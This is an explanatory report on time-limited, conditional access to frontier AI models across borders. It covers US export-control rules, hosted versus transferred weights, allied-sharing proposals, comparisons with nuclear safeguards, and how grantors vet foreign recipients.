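# Time-limited, conditional access to frontier AI models across borders

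## What it means to give a foreign user access to a frontier model

Under time-limited, conditional access, a government or AI developer (the grantor) lets a foreign government, firm or person (the recipient) use a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of the day, for a fixed period and within set limits. The grantor monitors how the recipient uses the model and can end access early. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), governments first used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department imposed them on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American developer Anthropic, and lifted them eighteen days later.

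People can use a model without having a copy of it. When someone types a question into a chat window, the text goes to a data centre, where the provider's computers run the model and send back a reply. The model is stored as files containing its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Someone with a usable copy of the weights and enough suitable computers can run the model without the developer, retrain it, remove its safeguards and pass copies on. A chat user can do only what the provider's interface allows, for as long as the provider allows it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a model as both information and a tool, and compares lending the tool to issuing a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

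### What the recipient keeps

The possible arrangements differ most on the day they end.

| Form of access | Where the weights are | What the recipient still holds afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted access | On the provider's computers | Saved outputs, and anything it built from them |
| Encrypted local deployment | On the recipient's premises, encrypted | Saved outputs, and a file that should be useless without a key |
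| Full transfer of weights | On the recipient's computers, readable | The whole model |
| Rented computing power | The customer brings or trains its own model | Every model it trained or ran there |

Under hosted access, the recipient uses the model over a network, through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets the recipient's own software send requests to the model. Every request passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can count requests, refuse some of them, change the rules or close the account. Hosted access can also allow more than sending questions and receiving answers. Shevlane describes providers that let a user retrain a model remotely, with the provider vetting each change, or that run an outside researcher's analysis tool on the model and send back only the results.

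Encrypted local deployment is meant for recipients who cannot depend on a connection or will not send their data abroad. The weights arrive encrypted, and the machine on the recipient's premises can run the model only with a secret key. In a typical design, the hardware first produces an attestation, a cryptographic report that identifies the machine and the software running on it. The grantor checks the report and then releases a key that works for a limited time. Shevlane's survey of the technical literature as of 2022 covers models that perform well only when given such a key, and licence keys that expire. He thought these methods were probably less secure than their cloud equivalents and called the whole approach "an uphill struggle", partly because the developer cannot directly see what the user does. If someone extracts readable weights while the model is running, the arrangement becomes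 a full transfer, possibly without the grantor's knowledge.

After a full transfer, the grantor cannot reliably enforce an end date. A contract can oblige the recipient to delete the files, but the grantor has no reliable way to confirm that no copy survives. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) argue in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that, with models anyone can download, one poor decision creates a risk everywhere and indefinitely. A private transfer to a single ministry creates a narrower risk at first, but the risk stays narrow only if the ministry guards the files as well as the developer did.

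Renting computing power differs from getting access to a model, though people often discuss the two together. The customer runs its own software on chips in somebody else's data centre. It gets no access to any models the provider may have, but it can train or run its own, which is why the US government cares. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how, by the mid-2020s, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for larger rentals, measured by total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip computing power in US export rules. Ending a rental stops further work on the rented chips but does not affect any model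 the customer has already finished training.

A user with hosted access can reproduce some of a model's abilities through distillation, without copying its weights. The user sends the model a large number of prompts, saves the answers, and trains a second model to produce similar ones. The user keeps this second model after the account closes. Shevlane discusses this under the older name "model stealing" and suggests limiting it with query quotas. Per-account quotas are less effective against a campaign that spreads its queries over many accounts. Distillation is also an ordinary engineering technique. In one protective method Shevlane surveys, the developer distils its own model into a smaller, simpler one and shares that instead, so that the recipient cannot study the original's structure.

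### Time limit, cap, monitoring, revocability

These grants combine four features. A time limit is a date, set in advance by policy, when access ends unless the grantor renews it. A cap is a numerical limit on users, computing power, capability, or tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). Monitoring means that the grantor, or someone acting for it, observes the use, whether by reading requests or only counting them. Revocability is the power to end access before the agreed date.

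Access can be revocable, time-limited or monitored without being all three. An ordinary chatbot subscription is revocable because the provider can close the account, but it renews every month with no set end date. A foreign ministry might instead run an encrypted model on a machine with no outside connection, using a key that expires on 31 December. That access has a time limit, but nobody abroad can see or count the ministry's queries, and if relations worsen in March, nobody abroad can switch the model off before the key expires.

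US export licences from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) generally last four years, and BIS can suspend or revoke them without notice. Licences for goods limit quantity and value, but those for software and technology do not, so a cap on software has to come from a special condition. BIS can order a shipment of goods back while it is still at sea, but revoking a software licence does not remove the file from a foreign computer. A grant of model weights can therefore be fully revocable in law but irrevocable in practice, while hosted access is revocable in both senses.

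### The vocabulary of export control

US export rules apply to people and purposes as well as physical goods. Under BIS definitions, a licence is the bureau's authorisation for an export or another regulated activity, and a licence exception is a standing permission to carry out such activity without a licence under stated conditions. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups, such as refugees. The term also covers foreign governments and companies not organised in the United States.

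BIS defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States, but an export can also happen inside the country. If an engineer on a work visa in California reads controlled source code, the law treats this as a deemed export to the country of her most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A colleague with a green card can read the same code freely. Sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and showing controlled source code to a Vietnamese national in Germany can count as one too.

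End-use controls depend on what the recipient will do with an item. Under BIS's *§ 744.1 General provisions*, an exporter has to check every transaction against a list of restricted uses and users, including nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons work and some supercomputing. The same item can therefore need a licence for one buyer but not for another. The duty can also arise after delivery, because a change of use or user within the same foreign country counts as a transfer. BIS defines "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, and infers it from wilful avoidance of the facts, so not asking does not protect a supplier. Suppliers therefore use know-your-customer checks to verify who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do.

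Sending readable weights abroad is the simplest form of access to classify under these terms, at least where a control covers the weights, because it is a transmission out of the country. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 explicitly added model weights to the regulations, but BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports.

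BIS does not treat sending or storing unclassified software abroad as an export if the software is end-to-end encrypted to a set standard, no third party gets the means of decryption, and nobody deliberately stores the file in a country under a US arms embargo. This exemption covers an encrypted file in transit or in storage. To run the model, however, the recipient needs a working key abroad, and BIS controls a software key at the same level as the software it unlocks. That includes keys that renew an existing permission. If the government imposes a licence requirement after the first delivery, for instance because the recipient has been blacklisted, the requirement applies to later keys. A deployment that needs a new key every few months therefore lets the government reconsider access each time.

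With hosted access, only text crosses the border. BIS had long advised that a company that supplies only computing capacity ships no item to the user, so the service falls outside the regulations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats the November rule as a significant exception to that advice and questions whether BIS has the statutory authority for all of it. The guidance concerned computing power rather than answers from a model, but the same doubt applies to any attempt to license hosted access as though it were a shipment.

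### Structured access, and practice since 2022

The idea that a developer can offer controlled use of a model instead of releasing it predates these legal problems. Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, named it structured access in 2022. The debate at the time was about which models and code researchers should publish. He thought that choice too crude, because no amount of published information lets people do only good things with a model. Microsoft researchers had tried a partial release with a chatbot called DialoGPT. Worried about offensive replies, they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it without restriction.

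Under structured access, the developer supervises the user's interaction with the model instead of handing the model over. This needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model, for what purposes, and which capabilities they can use. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those rules by altering the model or building another like it. Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, a language model OpenAI offered to approved users through an API. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe (such as extracting keywords from a passage), banned others (such as spam), and judged the rest case by case. Shevlane also pointed to laboratories that print DNA to order and have to screen customers' requests.

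He recognised the objection that this concentrates power in the developers. He answered that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access, and that developers could also refuse access to governments that want AI for political repression. Kembery and colleagues later defined an access decision more precisely, as a choice about which group gets which style of access (querying, inspecting, retraining, modifying) to which part of a model, and under what circumstances. They also asked governments to consider how to help people whose access is withdrawn, a question that received little attention in 2024. By then, *structured access* had also come to describe programmes for outside researchers, and *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) called for standard protocols for granting it.

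Developers have since moved towards giving access to smaller groups, and the state has taken a larger role. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release and, in a project called Glasswing, let a few dozen cybersecurity vendors, large technology companies and the US government test it. Organisations or states approved for such selective access are often called trusted partners, a term the US government has used without publishing a definition. In June a presidential executive order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days to review certain models before release. HSF Kramer also cites reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, beginning with a small group of approved organisations.

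Providers are also changing what they ask users. For GPT-3, OpenAI mostly asked applicants what they planned to build. After the June controls, Anthropic amended its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality.

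## The main proposals and what each would grant

The US order of 12 June 2026 cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The G7 leaders met three days later in Évian-les-Bains, France, where the Europeans among them asked the US to share its best models. Researchers had been drafting schemes for sharing access since at least 2024. Their proposals range from subsidised subscriptions for poor countries to a model that several governments would fund and train together. Most of the detail concerns who should get access, with very little on how long it should last.

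### Access for trusted allies

The Évian proposal was called "trusted partners". Unnamed sources in The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* described an agreement that would let G7 countries use advanced American models to build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China. A trusted partner could be a country or a company, according to the Reuters report in Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. A diplomat told Bloomberg that partners would first have to pass a formal check that they posed no national security risk, as reported in Arabic in Al Bayan's *ماكرون يبحث عن طريقة لتجاوز حظر ترامب على نماذج «أنثروبيك»*. Diplomatic sources in The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) called the talks "delicate and evolving", and basic terms were still unsettled, including which models a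 partner would get and for how long.

The choice between countries and companies as trusted partners affects who can qualify for access and who has a say in the terms. If France were the trusted partner, a French hospital or a small software firm could expect to qualify through its government. If the partners were companies, a large bank could qualify on its own, and its government might have no say in the terms.

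French President Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the summit, argued that sharing was in America's interest because nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment. He wanted security agencies to cooperate first, government to government, as Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports, and he promised more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation failed. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that European and American financial systems are interconnected, so both sides gain if European firms can safely use the best models.

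Macron expected progress within weeks. The leaders' joint statement assigned finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets, but it commits nobody to sharing a model. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays an October 2026 Telegraph report that the Trump administration had dropped its request that developers keep unreleased models from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangers. British officials can now examine such a model before release, but that does not entitle any British company to use it. In November the United States and nine other countries, including Britain, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on secure AI supply chains. It sets up working groups on AI adoption and other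 subjects, but Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) lists no promise of model access among the declaration's terms.

*America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence*, a September 2026 essay in Chicago Policy Review, gives a fuller account of what allies might receive. It argues that selling ordinary AI products everywhere still benefits the United States, because foreign customers adopt American standards and help fund the next models, but that releasing the most capable systems everywhere is riskier, because a rival can copy or distil them. The essay therefore expects broad access below the frontier and selective access at the top, through what it calls capability tiering. While the former AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into groups, capability tiering would give them different versions of the same American system. These versions could differ in performance,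 available tools, release date and how closely the provider monitors them.

Defence exports are a rough precedent. The United States has sometimes kept its most advanced weapons for itself and sold allies capable but more tightly controlled ones. But the provider of a hosted model can alter it or switch it off at any time, whereas a fighter aircraft changes little after delivery. According to the essay, close allies such as Japan, Britain and Australia are likely to bargain for better models, shorter delays and firmer guarantees. Other partners may have to accept tighter monitoring and shorter notice of withdrawal.

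Chicago Policy Review recommends an allied-access framework so that access doesn't come to depend on improvised decisions. Washington would tell each ally what determines the level of capability it can access, when the United States can restrict that access, and what protection the ally has against a sudden cut-off. The framework would treat hosted models separately from transfers of weights, and would state when security concerns can change a commercial release. Allies in the higher tiers would have to meet common cybersecurity standards, report incidents, control who their end users are, and limit onward transfer, which could mean reselling a hosted account to a firm in a country without access or passing on the weight files. The United States would revoke access only in emergencies, not as a routine means of pressure.

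The essay does not define the tiers, and what an ally gets would depend on the definition. If a tier is a fixed level of ability, the ally's special access adds nothing once ordinary commercial models reach that level. If a tier is a fixed distance behind the best American model, the ally's version keeps improving but never catches up. Allies would also want a definition of "emergency", because the government that declares one gains leverage from it.

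Allies need to know the rules for access in order to plan. R Street Institute's *What Ukraine’s Battlefield Openness Can Teach Washington About AI Access* objects that the June executive order promises early access to a few "trusted partners" without defining the phrase, and selects them through a classified process. The think tank adds that the administration has restricted, suspended and then cleared frontier models without criteria that outsiders could identify. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes American companies as keen to join the trusted-partner programme but confused about it.

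The R Street Institute presents Ukraine as the better example. Ukraine's defence ministry runs a platform called TrophyLab, where it shares schematics, known weaknesses and physical samples of captured Russian weapons. Allied militaries and intelligence services and hundreds of firms from Ukraine and partner countries can use it. The ministry vets them under published criteria and can withdraw their access.

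The comparison with sharing details of captured Russian weapons supports publishing the rules more than it supports admitting many users. The technical details of a captured weapon mostly help the people defending against it. A model that finds flaws in software helps attackers as much as defenders, so every additional user brings some risk. But a government could publish its criteria and still admit only a few applicants. After the ministry closes a firm's account, the firm still has any schematics it saved, just as a model's user keeps saved outputs after access ends.

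R Street Institute also worries that a short list of domestic recipients would give early access to organisations that already defend themselves well, such as the largest banks and wealthy university hospitals, while smaller institutions that need more help would wait. A list of foreign partners could have the same problem if size and reputation were the easiest things for officials to check.

### Access in return for accepting rules

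Access can also be offered in return for safety commitments. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement whose members would regulate frontier AI at home to a common standard, share the benefits of safe systems, and work together to keep non-members from building or acquiring high-risk ones. The title recalls "Atoms for Peace", Eisenhower's 1953 speech on using nuclear technology peacefully while limiting its dangers.

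Model access is part of the bargain's benefit-sharing, which compensates countries for the burdens of safety regulation. O'Keefe wants the recipients, especially countries in the Global South, to take the lead in saying which benefits would attract them. They might choose subsidised access to frontier models, help adapting models to local needs, dedicated inference capacity (computers set aside for running models), support for building domestic skills and industry, or cash.

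The United States and its allies can enforce the bargain because they control the supply of chips. O'Keefe says the US and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. They can deny chips and data centres to countries that do not join, and a member that breaks the rules would risk being expelled and losing frontier hardware and software.

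O'Keefe saw that expulsion might not be enough, because a recipient could defect from the agreement and "still walk away with shared assets" such as computing power and model weights. He therefore wants benefits that help the recipient but that a defector cannot use against the agreement. The items on his list differ a lot by that standard. Hosted access is the easiest to end. Nobody can recover cash that a government has spent or skills that its engineers have learned, but neither gives the departing country a frontier model. The risk from dedicated inference capacity depends on where the computers are, because a government can seize machines on its own territory. Readable weights are the worst case, because the departing country can keep the model itself.

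Monitoring under *Chips for Peace* would target governments more than individual users. Experts from a central organisation would inspect members, members would assess each other, and powerful states would keep using intelligence and diplomacy to find violations. O'Keefe also suggests procedures to "check the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". Such procedures would restrain actions like the order of June 2026, which the US alone imposed on users in every other country. He admits that nobody yet knows whether states can verify compliance at an acceptable cost, and he leaves open whether only democracies could join.

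Price is a more basic obstacle for many countries. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), considers how to spread AI's benefits to low- and middle-income countries. A country could receive resources for building AI (such as chips, data or training for engineers), access to finished systems, or a share of the money AI companies make. Access to finished systems could come through an application, an API or weights that anyone can download.

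In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. A year's subscription therefore took at least a fifth of the average income in countries the World Bank classed as low-income, where that average was $1,145 or less per person. Dennis and colleagues suggest lowering the cost through more efficient or openly available models, government subsidies, or lower prices in poorer countries. The United States already had a small programme of this kind, through which its Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI technology. Customers in rich countries can get around regional pricing by using a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be somewhere cheaper. A VPN would also let a user in a lower tier of the allied-access framework pose as a user in a higher one, unless the provider checks identity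 as well as location.

The GovAI report recommends starting with digital infrastructure and with applications for development goals in fields such as health, education and farming, which carry less risk than access to a general-purpose frontier model. For example, a model that only identifies crop diseases is of little use for a cyberattack. People without reliable electricity, broadband or a suitable device would also gain little from access to a frontier model.

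The report also describes how supporters of benefit sharing have conflicting motives, which affects every revocable grant. Some want poorer countries to gain control over their own technology, while others want to strengthen alliances or reduce a rival's influence. A government with the second aim may see the power to withdraw access as an advantage, because it can use that power to influence the recipient's policy. People who care about the recipient's independence would call this coercion. A grant that the US government can end at any time therefore serves American foreign policy better than it serves the recipient's self-determination, even if access is free.

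### A model that allies train together

In all these schemes, a country or company that already has a frontier model decides whether to share it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) instead proposes making the recipients partners from the start, through a US-led public-private partnership. Allied governments and leading companies would pay for a very large computing cluster and train a frontier model on it. The proposed allies are liberal democracies such as Britain, the EU's NATO members, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia.

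Part of the reason is the cost of training frontier models. Belfield calculated that if past trends continued, a single training run would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion within a decade, and that the cluster would typically cost about ten times as much as the run. Allies also have things the United States needs, including the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines and the Taiwanese factories that make most of the chips, which gives them bargaining power that an ordinary customer for hosted access lacks.

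Belfield's main precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, in which a country's tier reflected how much it paid, how much technology it received and how early it got the aircraft. He expects the American government to make the main decisions in the AI partnership as well. Allies could raise concerns or leave, but probably would not have a vote. The clusters would be in the United States, protected by its security agencies.

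Once the model exists, the partnership could deliver it in two ways. One is through a central API open to users in all participating countries. Keeping the weights in one place lowers the risk of theft and misuse. This is close to what AI companies already sell, except that governments would share control of the service.

The other way is to send the weights to a licensed operator in each participating country, which could be a company or a public agency. The operator could fine-tune the model, meaning train it further for a particular use, and offer API access to people in its own country. Belfield's reasons are that participants may want the weights themselves and that running the model in several places can be faster and more efficient. The operators would need monitoring to prevent them from copying the model, transferring it to others, or fine-tuning it in ways that give it dangerous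 capabilities. An International AI Agency, which Belfield also proposes, could oversee both the transfer and the operators.

The two services might look identical to a hospital in Osaka, but different parties could end them. With the central API, the partnership could close the hospital's account directly. If a Japanese operator ran the model, the partnership would have to persuade or compel that operator to act. If the dispute were with the operator itself, the partnership would be trying to withdraw a model already on the operator's own computers.

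Licensing operators also creates more sites that a thief could target. Belfield uses a security scale from the research organisation RAND that runs from SL1, the weakest, to SL5. Protection against determined state attackers requires SL4 or SL5, and he wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached even SL3. One American site under government protection might reach the required level. But ten licensed operators would mean ten more sites that needed the same protection, and a thief would have to get into only one of them.

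Belfield stresses that allies could always withdraw from the partnership, but his account of the licensed operators has no procedure for recovering the model from a country that withdraws. That country would be the defector O'Keefe warned about. Among private, purely national and allied projects, Belfield ranks the allied one first for legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility.

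### The terms compared

The table compares the proposals on seven terms that a grantor and recipient would have to settle. A dash marks a term the proposal leaves open.

| Proposal | Recipient | Form of access | Duration | Cap | Monitoring | Rule on copying | Who can revoke |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belfield: central API | Users in participating allied countries | Hosted | – | – | – | Weights stay with the partnership | – |
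| Belfield: licensed operators | One or more companies or agencies in each country | Weights for the operator, hosted access for local users | – | – | Of operators, possibly by an international agency | No copying or onward transfer | – |
| Chicago Policy Review | Allies, by tier | Hosted, with separate terms for weights | – | Capability tiers, without figures | By the provider, with incident reports from allies | Limits on onward transfer | US government or provider, in an emergency |
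| O'Keefe | Member states that follow the safety rules | Subsidised access to models, among other benefits | – | – | Of states, by inspection and peer review | Security standards for anyone holding frontier weights | Expulsion from the agreement, by a procedure still to be settled |
| Dennis and colleagues | Low- and middle-income countries | Application, API or open weights | – | – | – | – | – |
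| R Street Institute | Organisations that meet published criteria | Early access to the most capable models | – | – | – | – | – |
| G7 trusted partners | Vetted countries or companies | – | – | – | – | – | – |

None of the proposals specifies all seven terms. The allied-access framework comes closest, since it covers everything except duration, at least in general terms. Some of the omissions are understandable, because the Évian plan was an idea under negotiation, Dennis and colleagues were surveying options, and R Street was criticising a selection process in the United States. But Belfield and O'Keefe describe whole institutions, and they do not set an end date either.

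This is probably because both treat access as a result of membership, so that it lasts as long as the membership does. Access with no end date is harder to end, because the grantor has to accuse the recipient of something or announce a change of policy, and either is a diplomatic event. If access expires on a known date, the grantor can decline to renew it. The allied-access framework has a version of this problem because it reserves revocation for emergencies. Without a fixed term, the United States would have no routine occasion to reconsider a grant that had become unwise but not dangerous. A fixed term would make the emergency rule more workable and tell the ally how long it could rely on the service.

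Nobody proposes a numerical cap for security purposes. Caps are common in commerce. Dennis and colleagues note that in January 2025 Google let developers make up to 50 free requests a day to its Gemini 1.5 Pro model. Such limits control costs and encourage people to pay. A security cap would have to be based on an estimate of harm, such as the number of answers a recipient would need to distil the model.

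### How far weights resemble nuclear fuel

Belfield compares the licensed-operator plan to the supply of nuclear fuel. A central plant enriches uranium to the low level that power stations need, then ships it to them securely. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nobody diverts the material. Similarly, the partnership would produce the model and send it to licensed operators, and the International AI Agency would check on them.

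Fuel inspection depends heavily on counting. In simplified form, the inspector's calculation is:

*missing material = opening stock + deliveries − removals − closing stock*

If a store begins the year with 60 fuel assemblies, receives 40 and sends 50 to the reactor, it should have 50 left. If the inspector finds 49, the operator has to explain where the missing one went. The same principle applies to real accounts, though they are messier because some nuclear material comes as powder or liquid and every measurement has an error.

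For an operator that begins the year with one copy of a model, receives none, sends none away and still has one at the end, the formula gives zero. It would also give zero if an employee had copied the files, because copying leaves the original in place. Counting therefore cannot detect such copying, which is what inspectors most need to detect.

Inspectors would have to look for signs of copying instead, by checking who logged in, how much data left the network, and whether the hardware ever exposed the weights in readable form. They would also have to monitor continuously, because someone could copy a model in a few hours and then delete the logs, whereas a nuclear inspector can still detect a missing fuel assembly a year later.

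Fuel also runs out. Most power reactors refuel every year or two, so a supplier can eventually stop a station from operating by stopping deliveries. Model weights do not wear out, but they lose value as better models appear, so a grantor can put pressure on an operator by withholding the next version. That pressure is considerable while models improve quickly, but the operator can keep using the model it has. Encrypted local deployment uses expiring keys to try to make access run out as fuel does.

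Warning times also differ. Low-enriched uranium cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment, which takes specialised facilities and a lot of time. Removing a model's safeguards or fine-tuning it for a harmful purpose takes a small fraction of the computing power used to train it. Belfield wants monitors to watch for dangerous fine-tuning, but they might have days to react, while nuclear inspectors could have weeks or months.

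O'Keefe compares uranium to chips, which is a better match. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, and few companies make them. Belfield notes that the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of countries that coordinate their nuclear export rules, each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Tracking chips also gives some protection against stolen weights, because a thief needs chips to run the model, but running it for a small team takes far fewer chips than training it or serving a whole country. O'Keefe himself calls the comparison imperfect. AI has many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, and nuclear inspection methods took decades to develop.

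## Choosing the recipient and the form of access

The labels "ally" and "trusted partner" are too vague to decide whether a particular company should get access. Whoever handles the application has to find out who the company is, who owns it, where it operates, who works there, what it wants the model for and how well it protects its systems. The answers also affect the form of access. A grantor might let a company query a hosted model but refuse to put an encrypted copy of the same model in the company's server room.

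### What a grantor needs to know

All the other checks depend on knowing who the customer is. A provider that has only a customer's email address and payment card cannot apply a rule about ownership or nationality. Anthropic had this problem with the export controls of June 2026. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a Just Security article on export law, reports that the company could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

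Beneficial owners are the people or companies that ultimately control the applicant, sometimes through several holding companies. They matter because they can replace the managers and tell the new ones to hand over whatever the company has. An applicant may not have a single location, because its registration, head office, engineers and data centre can be in four different countries. Staff nationality matters because of the deemed-export rule.

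It is difficult to hold a recipient to an intended use, because the same abilities serve defence and attack. A provider can reduce the problem by offering less than the whole model. For example, Anthropic plans to expand its Cyber Verification Program, and the expansion would let many more organisations use capabilities like those of Mythos for specific defensive tasks.

The security standard depends on what the recipient has to protect. With a local deployment, a thief could steal the model. With hosted access, a thief could steal a login or saved answers, and the provider can at least cancel the login.

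### One company under different tests

Suppose a software company in Singapore applies for access. A Chinese company owns 60 per cent of it, and its Singaporean founders own the rest. Of its 20 engineers, ten are citizens of Singapore, five of China, three of India and two of the United States. Two of the five Chinese citizens have become permanent residents of Singapore. The grantor wants to keep the model from China but is willing to let the other three countries have it.

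| Test | Result | Engineers who could use the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head office of the applicant | Singapore: pass | 20 |
| Head office of the parent company | China: fail | 0 |
| Majority ownership | 60 per cent Chinese: fail | 0 |
| Citizenship of each engineer | Varies by person | 15 |
| Latest citizenship or permanent residency of each engineer | Varies by person | 17 |

The company's location in Singapore is reassuring, but it doesn't show the grantor who controls the company. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists Singapore among the countries that signed November's declaration on AI supply chains. The signatories say they will work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Because a company in a signatory country can still be controlled from elsewhere, a rule about headquarters has to specify whether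 it means the applicant's or the parent's. US officials have already run into this difference. In June 2026 the podcast ChinaTalk discussed an "overseas-subsidiary loophole" and the emergency patch for it.

Some developers have their own ownership rules. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in places Anthropic does not serve, such as China. The Singapore company would fail that test wherever its engineers worked.

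Indirect ownership can be counted in more than one way. Suppose the Chinese company instead holds 60 per cent of a Dutch holding company, which holds 80 per cent of the Singapore company. The Chinese company's share of the profits is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, or 48 per cent, so a rule based on that share would admit the applicant. But the Chinese company controls the Dutch one, which controls the Singapore one, so a rule based on control would reject the applicant.

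A nationality test applies to the company's staff but not to its owner. Fifteen of the 20 engineers qualify by passport. Under the deemed-export rule, the two Chinese citizens who settled in Singapore count as Singaporean, so 17 qualify. The company would have to keep the other three away from the model.

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on military technology, contain a test based on conduct. Just Security explains that section 126.18 does not bar an employee for nationality alone. An employer can screen staff for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, or business ties. If the grantor borrowed this test, a Singaporean manager who flew to the Chinese parent every month could do worse on it than a Chinese engineer who had not been back for ten years.

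The tests give different results because they address different ways of losing the model. An ownership test addresses the risk that the parent company will order its subsidiary to share something. A nationality test addresses the risk that an employee will take knowledge home, or that a foreign government will pressure the employee. A location test mostly establishes which country's courts and police the grantor can turn to.

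This company's ownership should matter more if the grantor is considering a local deployment, because the parent could tell its subsidiary to let outside technicians work on the machine that holds the weights. With hosted access, the parent could still ask an approved engineer to query the model on its behalf, but the provider could see the traffic and close the account. A cautious grantor could therefore offer the company hosted accounts in the names of approved engineers and refuse it a local copy. A grantor more worried about the content of the model's answers would refuse both.

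### How Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen

Anthropic chooses partners for Project Glasswing mainly by how much damage an attack on them would do. The roughly 50 organisations that joined in April 2026 used Mythos Preview to search their own software and, by Anthropic's count, found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. They include power, water, healthcare and communications companies, along with businesses and nonprofits that maintain widely used software. For most partners, Anthropic estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner must meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

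Choosing by potential harm favours software suppliers over the utilities of small countries. An attack on a water company that serves only Singapore's six million people would be a national disaster, but it could not affect anywhere near 100 million people. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. In the next rounds, it plans to prioritise more providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers.

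The Financial Times, citing a person familiar with the matter, named 14 of the countries in the June group. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces the list: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Only four of the nine countries that signed the November declaration with the United States are on it. The list is incomplete, so Singapore or Britain may also have been in the group. Even so, a country's status as a supply-chain partner is a poor predictor of whether its companies have the model.

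OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak, for its own cyber model. One developer can accept a recipient before the other has agreed terms with it. On 1 July, the day after the United States lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber and was still seeking Mythos through Glasswing. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports his remarks and adds that Anthropic and the administration were continuing with the Glasswing expansion and that the Commerce Department could still withdraw access.

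Developers may no longer have the final decision on who gets access. In July CNBC reported that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak would need government approval through a new programme called Gold Eagle. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, CNBC relied on two people familiar with the matter, while a White House official said the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. Quartz (2026) also takes its account from CNBC, so neither article independently confirms the other.

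There is better evidence that the government influenced the staged release of GPT-5.6. In a 26 June statement quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI confirmed the government's request and said it had told officials which partners were taking part. All of the partners appear to have been American. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* describes them as a handful of US companies and organisations that the White House had approved. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, so foreign users waited about two weeks longer than the first American ones.

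### Executive Order 14409 and foreign partners

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, the day Anthropic announced the Glasswing expansion. Under the order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified process to decide which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as a "covered frontier model". A covered model then goes through the voluntary government review, which lasts up to 30 days, before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government select those partners together to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure.

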